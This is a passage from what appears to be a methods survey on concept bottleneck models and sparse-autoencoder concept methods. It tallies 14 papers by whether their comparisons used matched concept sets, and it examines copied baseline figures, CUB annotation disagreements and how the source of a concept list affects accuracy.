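The methods used the same number of concepts but differed in capacity. Each MCD or HU-MCD concept is a subspace with several dimensions, while most of the other methods use a single direction per concept. Five of the methods learn each class's concepts only from images of that class. Kumar and Ahuja think this explains much of these methods' error, because SURF also applies the concepts to images of every other class. That error may not matter to a user who only wants to know why a crow was classified as a crow.

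The number of concepts can change how the methods rank, too. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts and less faithful with many, so comparing them at a single number of concepts could favour either one. Four of the other methods barely improved or got worse with more concepts. SURF also works only on a network's final layer, so it can't test an SAE trained on an earlier layer.

### Names, dictionary size and human concepts

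None of these tests uses the names a method gives its features, but only some work without human concepts, and most depend on dictionary size.

| Test | Uses the features' names | Needs human concepts | Effect of dictionary size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall of named features | Yes | Yes | More features can receive more names |
| Matching to annotations | No | Yes | Rises by chance, largely corrected by an untrained SAE |
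| Editing attributes | No | Yes | No chance gain seen, but real alignment can fall |
| Cone coverage | No | Yes, through the CBM | Rises even for random features |
| Best-match spatial scores | No | Yes | Rises by chance |
| Consistency at equal budgets | No | No | Fixed by design |
| SURF | No | No | Depends on the number of concepts per class |

Recall of named features depends on both the names and the size of the dictionary. SURF at several fixed budgets and consistency at equal budgets depend on neither, but they don't measure whether a method found the concepts a user cares about. Editing attributes comes closest to testing this without rewarding a large dictionary, but it requires thousands of edited images.

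A practical way to compare DN-CBM with an ordinary CBM on birds would be to match both models' concept scores to the same CUB annotations, with random controls of the same size, and test the matches on new images. Repeating the test with DN-CBM's own names would show how much of any deficit a better word list could make up.

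## How often published comparisons matched concept sets

Many methods accept any list of phrases, so researchers could often compare them on the same concepts. We looked for a published count of how often they do and found none. The closest evidence we found is from Knab and colleagues, who say that many papers on CBMs report results without accounting for the size of the concept set, which favours larger sets. They don't say how many papers do this, and they discuss only the size of the sets, not how often two methods used the same concepts.

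We therefore tallied 14 papers. The tally shows what some researchers did and why, but not how common each practice is in the field.

### Coding the comparisons

The tally includes papers that introduce a method and compare it quantitatively with at least one earlier concept-based method. It excludes studies that only evaluate existing methods, such as those by Debole and colleagues and Skirzyński and colleagues, even though both made matched comparisons.

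Each paper's main comparison gets one of five codes:

- **Matched:** all the methods start from the same concept set.
- **Equal in number only:** the methods use the same number of concepts, but from different sets.
- **Unmatched and disclosed:** the sets differ, and the paper tells readers so or says where each method's concepts come from.
- **Unmatched without comment:** the sets differ, and the paper doesn't mention it.
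- **Not stated:** readers can't tell which concepts some of the methods used.

We didn't pick the papers at random. Most of them contain informative experiments on concept sets, so we probably selected researchers who had thought about the problem more than most. We also coded a paper only if we could tell where each method's concepts came from. That rules out the code "not stated" and makes "unmatched without comment" unlikely, so we can't use the tally to estimate how often papers don't tell readers whether the concept sets matched.

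*Language in a Bottle* (2022) introduced LaBo, which prompts GPT-3 for sentences about each class, cuts them into short phrases and keeps 50 phrases per class. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan et al. (2026) use a multimodal model to caption each image, and a text classifier then predicts the class from the caption alone.

| Paper and method | Year | Concept sets | Code | Scores at stake |
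| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oikarinen and Weng (CLIP-Dissect) | 2022 | Several word lists, up to 20,000 words; Broden for Network Dissection; free text for MILAN | Unmatched and disclosed | Similarity of label to class name |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues (post-hoc CBM) | 2022 | The 112 CUB attributes for both methods | Matched | Performance for a given amount of annotation |
| *Language in a Bottle* (LaBo) | 2022 | 50 GPT-3 phrases per class; ConceptNet for post-hoc CBM; descriptions written by people for CompDL | Unmatched and disclosed | Task accuracy |
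| Oikarinen and colleagues (label-free CBM) | 2023 | GPT-3 phrases; the experts' attributes for post-hoc CBM on CUB | Unmatched and disclosed | Task accuracy |
| Feng and colleagues (BC-LLM) | 2024 | Each method finds its own with a language model | Unmatched and disclosed | Concept recall, prediction |
| Wu and colleagues (ReFT-r1, in AxBench) | 2025 | The same Neuronpedia concepts for all | Matched | Detection, steering |
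| Jeon and colleagues (locality-aware CBM) | 2025 | One GPT-4o list for all | Matched | Concept recall and precision, location, task accuracy |
| Sammani and colleagues (CLIP-free CBM) | 2025 | 20,000 common words for all | Matched | Task accuracy |
| Zhao and colleagues (PS-CBM) | 2026 | Each method's own, such as 291 concepts for Res-CBM and 8,192 for DN-CBM | Unmatched and disclosed | Task accuracy, CEA |
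| Shi and colleagues (MM-CBM) | 2026 | Each method's own, with five concepts per class | Equal in number only | Task accuracy |
| Gong and colleagues (PCBM-ReD) | 2026 | Concepts chosen to reconstruct image features; GPT-3 phrases for LaBo | Unmatched and disclosed | Task accuracy |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues (LINE) | 2026 | Free text for LINE; 20,000 words for CLIP-Dissect; 1,000 class names for INVERT | Unmatched and disclosed | AUC, MAD, correlation |
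| *AnyBottle* | 2026 | Selected SAE features; each baseline's own | Unmatched and disclosed | Accuracy relative to each model's teacher |
| Cagliyan et al. (caption bottleneck) | 2026 | Captions; each baseline's own | Unmatched and disclosed | Task accuracy |

Four of the 14 comparisons are matched, one is equal in number only, and nine are unmatched and disclosed.

Some of these coding decisions were close. Jeon and colleagues gave every model the same list, but the label-free CBM's filter then removed part of it. If "matched" required identical final sets, only three papers would qualify. Oikarinen and Weng also ran a smaller test in which CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection both used Broden's concepts, and *AnyBottle* includes a test in which both models draw on the same SAE features. If a matched test outside the main comparison were enough, at least six papers would qualify.

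A paper could also count as "disclosed" without listing every method's concepts. The Cagliyan et al. paper qualifies because the caption of its results table explains that its model predicts from captions while the others use image-derived concepts, but a reader would still have to open several other papers to find out which concepts each baseline used.

### Differences by family and year

Eleven of the 14 papers are about CBMs. Three used matched concept sets, one equalised the number of concepts and seven left the sets unmatched. Both neuron-labelling papers used unmatched sets, while the one paper on language models used matched sets. The tally doesn't include the papers that introduced VLG-CBM, DN-CBM, *CFM or Describe-and-Dissect, so it has very little on methods that discover their own concepts.

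All three papers from 2025 matched concept sets and none of the six from 2026 did, but we don't read a trend into so few papers. Half of the 2026 papers adjust for the mismatch. Zhao and colleagues penalise large concept sets, Shi and colleagues limit the number of concepts per class, and *AnyBottle* measures each model against its own teacher. The first two adjustments address the number of concepts and the third addresses differences between the underlying models, but none shows how the methods would rank with the same concepts.

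The tally covers only a small part of the CBM literature. The survey by Knab and colleagues reviewed 104 CBM papers (2 from 2020, 2 from 2021, 6 from 2022, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025). The tally includes only six CBM papers from those years, two of them from 2025. Skirzyński and colleagues found 123 CBM papers since 2020. Some of these papers won't contain a comparison that fits our rule, but most of the relevant ones are surely missing from the tally.

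Even a random sample of 14 would be too small to estimate how often comparisons matched concept sets, because four matched comparisons out of 14 would be consistent with a true share from about 8% to 58%. Coding 50 papers drawn at random from the survey's list would give the share to within about ten percentage points.

### Concept sets that match by default

The tally probably understates how often CBM papers make matched comparisons, because it includes few CBMs that learn from human annotations. These models often share a concept set by default.

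Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* how comparisons on the bird dataset CUB come to share a concept set. Of CUB's 312 attributes, Koh and colleagues kept 112, dropping those that were present in too few species after their majority vote. Evaluations of concept bottleneck models on CUB generally use this processed version. The comparison by Yuksekgonul and colleagues is matched because they took their 112 concepts from Koh and colleagues.

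*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) probably also matched concept sets. Its baselines are five earlier models, all implemented in one software library and using precomputed features. Models of this type normally learn from a dataset's annotations, so these probably shared the dataset's concepts. We left the paper out of the tally because this is only an inference.

CUB appears in 72 of the 123 papers that Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed, but this is not a count of matched comparisons, because a paper can use CUB's photographs without its concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues, for example, trained the label-free CBM on CUB without using the attribute names or annotations. Papers that say they use CUB's concepts may also use different sets of them. Klotz and colleagues tested SAEs against all 312 attributes rather than the usual 112.

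Two models can also use the same 112 concept names but learn from different labels. One team might train on the majority-vote labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species, and another on the original annotations of each photograph. Saralajew and colleagues found that the two sets of labels agree for only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Counting only the annotations that annotators were most certain about raised agreement to only about 84%, so careless guessing explains little of the disagreement.

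With majority-vote labels, a model can score well on concept accuracy on CUB by guessing the species and listing its typical features. A comparison with matched concept sets may therefore favour whichever method recognises species better.

Task accuracy has a similar problem, because much of it seems to come from information that the annotated concepts don't express. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on only the annotations of each photograph, and the best one identified the right species 37.5% of the time. Reported accuracies for widely used CBMs are over 70%. The 37.5% isn't a strict limit, because the annotations contain mistakes and a model can detect differences of degree that yes-or-no labels leave out.

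One experiment tested where the extra information enters by replacing a ResNet-50 with a network whose features each depend on only a small patch of the image. A classifier's accuracy at predicting species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. So if one concept bottleneck model (CBM) beats another by five points on the same 112 concepts, the choice of concept names can't be the cause, but the higher-scoring model may be taking in more information from the rest of the bird.

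### Copied results

Some comparisons are unmatched because many authors copy baseline results from earlier papers instead of running the baselines again. Copying is much less work and avoids the suspicion that they tuned a competitor badly, but the copied results were obtained with the earlier paper's concept set.

At least four papers in the tally appear to take baseline results from other papers, and none of the four matched concept sets. Cagliyan et al. say they did so, and Oikarinen and colleagues mark their post-hoc CBM figures as reported accuracy. *Language in a Bottle* gives two of the same post-hoc CBM figures. Gong and colleagues report averages for LaBo and for an unrestricted linear classifier that are identical to those in *Language in a Bottle*.

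Copying can make one method look like several. These are the accuracies that four papers give for the post-hoc CBM on CIFAR-100, with a dash where a paper gives no figure:

| Source | Concepts from annotated images | Concepts from ConceptNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | 43.2% | 56.0% |
| *Language in a Bottle* | – | 56.0% |
| Cagliyan et al. | 52.0% | – |

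The columns differ because they use different concept banks, and the rows may differ because Yuksekgonul and colleagues revised their results between versions of the paper. LaBo reached 69.1% on CIFAR-100, which is 13.1 points above the copied figure of 56.0% and 9.1 points above the 60.0% that Yuksekgonul and colleagues report. Cagliyan et al. report only the result for the weaker concept bank.

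An accuracy figure copied from another paper also depends on the underlying network used there. Cagliyan et al. list the label-free CBM at 58.6% on CUB, a figure they take from Zhao and colleagues, who ran it on CLIP's ResNet-50. Oikarinen and colleagues reported 74.31% for the label-free CBM, using a network trained on birds. The caption model scores 76.92%, which is about 18 points above the first figure but less than three above the second.

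Rerunning a baseline with its original concept set isn't always straightforward either. Oikarinen and colleagues report 211 concepts for CUB in their label-free CBM paper, while Debole and colleagues list 370 for the original implementation. For CIFAR-10, the label-free CBM paper uses 128 concepts in its main results but 142 in an appendix that tests the filters on a new set of GPT-3 answers. A team using "the label-free CBM's concepts" has to choose a version and should publish the list it used.

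### When the concept set is the contribution

Some authors leave the concept sets unmatched because a better set is part of their contribution. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to show that GPT-3 could replace the experts, and they could not have shown this if they had given the label-free CBM the experts' list. The same applies to LaBo, BC-LLM and the method of Gong and colleagues.

The concept sets in such comparisons can differ greatly in size. With 50 phrases per class, LaBo has up to 5,000 concepts on CIFAR-100, while the post-hoc CBM had 527 from ConceptNet. But size alone probably doesn't explain LaBo's lead. Cutting LaBo to five phrases per class, which would leave about 500 concepts on CIFAR-100, lowered its average accuracy over 11 datasets from 85.71% to 83.83% when it trained on all the images. With only one training image per class, the same cut lowered accuracy from 63.03% to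 52.54%. Differences in the number of concepts are therefore a bigger concern when comparisons use little training data.

Authors who want credit for their concept set can test it by putting other concepts into their own method. Oikarinen and colleagues did this in an appendix, where they replaced GPT-3 with ConceptNet, the source that the post-hoc CBM had used. Accuracy in percent was:

| Source of concepts | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
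| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 86.40 | 65.13 | 74.31 | 43.68 | 71.95 |
| ConceptNet | 86.30 | 63.62 | 2.19 | 42.49 | 71.52 |

The label-free CBM led the post-hoc CBM with ConceptNet concepts by 9.1 points on CIFAR-100. Changing the source of its concepts lowers its accuracy by only 1.5 points, so the source doesn't seem to explain the other 7.6. If we use the 60.0% from Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead of the copied figure, the lead shrinks to 5.1 points and the unexplained part to 3.6. These figures are rough because the two teams' ConceptNet lists weren't identical. Oikarinen and colleagues filtered theirs and looked up each word of a class name separately, so "great white shark" also brought in concepts related to "great".

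We find this appendix more informative about the method than the main table. It still lacks the accuracy of the post-hoc CBM with the GPT-3 phrases, which would complete the crossed design. That result would have been easy to obtain on CIFAR-100, because the post-hoc CBM can take its concepts as text and both teams used the same CLIP network.

Gong and colleagues ran a similar test. They replaced their own concepts with GPT-3 phrases like LaBo's and with a core list from WordNet, a database of English words, and kept the rest of their pipeline the same. Their own concepts gave the highest average accuracy across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB. This is good evidence that the concepts helped their method, but it doesn't show whether LaBo would also do better with those concepts.

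On ImageNet, *Language in a Bottle* compared GPT-3 phrases with phrases cut from WordNet definitions and Wikipedia sentences, after putting all of them through the same selection step. Human judges found that the GPT-3 phrases described their classes more accurately, and that the images CLIP matched to those phrases fitted them better. The experiment was designed to compare concept sets, so it makes sense that the sets differ and the method stays the same.

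### When a method can't use the other's list

Sometimes a matched comparison isn't possible. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared their method with the original CBM only on CUB, because their other datasets had no concept annotations for the training images and the original CBM can't be trained without them.

The label-free CBM can take any concept list, but ConceptNet had almost nothing for CUB class names as specific as "Groove billed Ani", and accuracy fell to 2.19%. We would learn very little about either method from a comparison on that list, even though the concept sets would match.

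Methods that generate free text have no fixed concept list to share with other methods. A caption can mention anything the multimodal model detects, and a LINE label can be any phrase its language model generates. These methods' outputs could still supply concepts to other methods. For example, researchers could give CLIP-Dissect the phrases LINE produced for a network as candidates and compare how well the two methods assign them.

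Methods that discover their concepts can share a dictionary. *AnyBottle* compares its small selection of SAE features with a linear classifier on the same SAE's full dictionary in one of its tests. AnyBottle needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts on five of six datasets, and a better dictionary can't explain this result because both models drew on the same features. The paper's comparison with other teams' CBMs doesn't use a shared dictionary, so the paper counts as unmatched in the tally.

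### What authors call a fair comparison

Convention may be another reason. Three papers use the phrase "fair comparison" to describe their choice of network, without mentioning concepts in those passages. Oikarinen and colleagues used the same networks as the post-hoc CBM on CIFAR and CUB. *Language in a Bottle* switched to a smaller CLIP network when comparing LaBo with the post-hoc CBM, and to another one for CompDL. *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) ran the post-hoc CBM on the CLIP network that LaBo uses by default.

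Matching the network is important, as the two CUB results for the label-free CBM show. It is also easier than matching concepts, because every CBM starts from some network and researchers can usually swap it without changing the method. To match concepts, they have to decide whether the concept list is part of the method. Oikarinen and colleagues treat it as part of theirs, since generating and filtering the list is their first step, while Sammani and colleagues treat it as something the user supplies. Under the first view, a comparison on the same network already looks complete, and there is no reason to rerun the post-hoc CBM with GPT-3's phrases.
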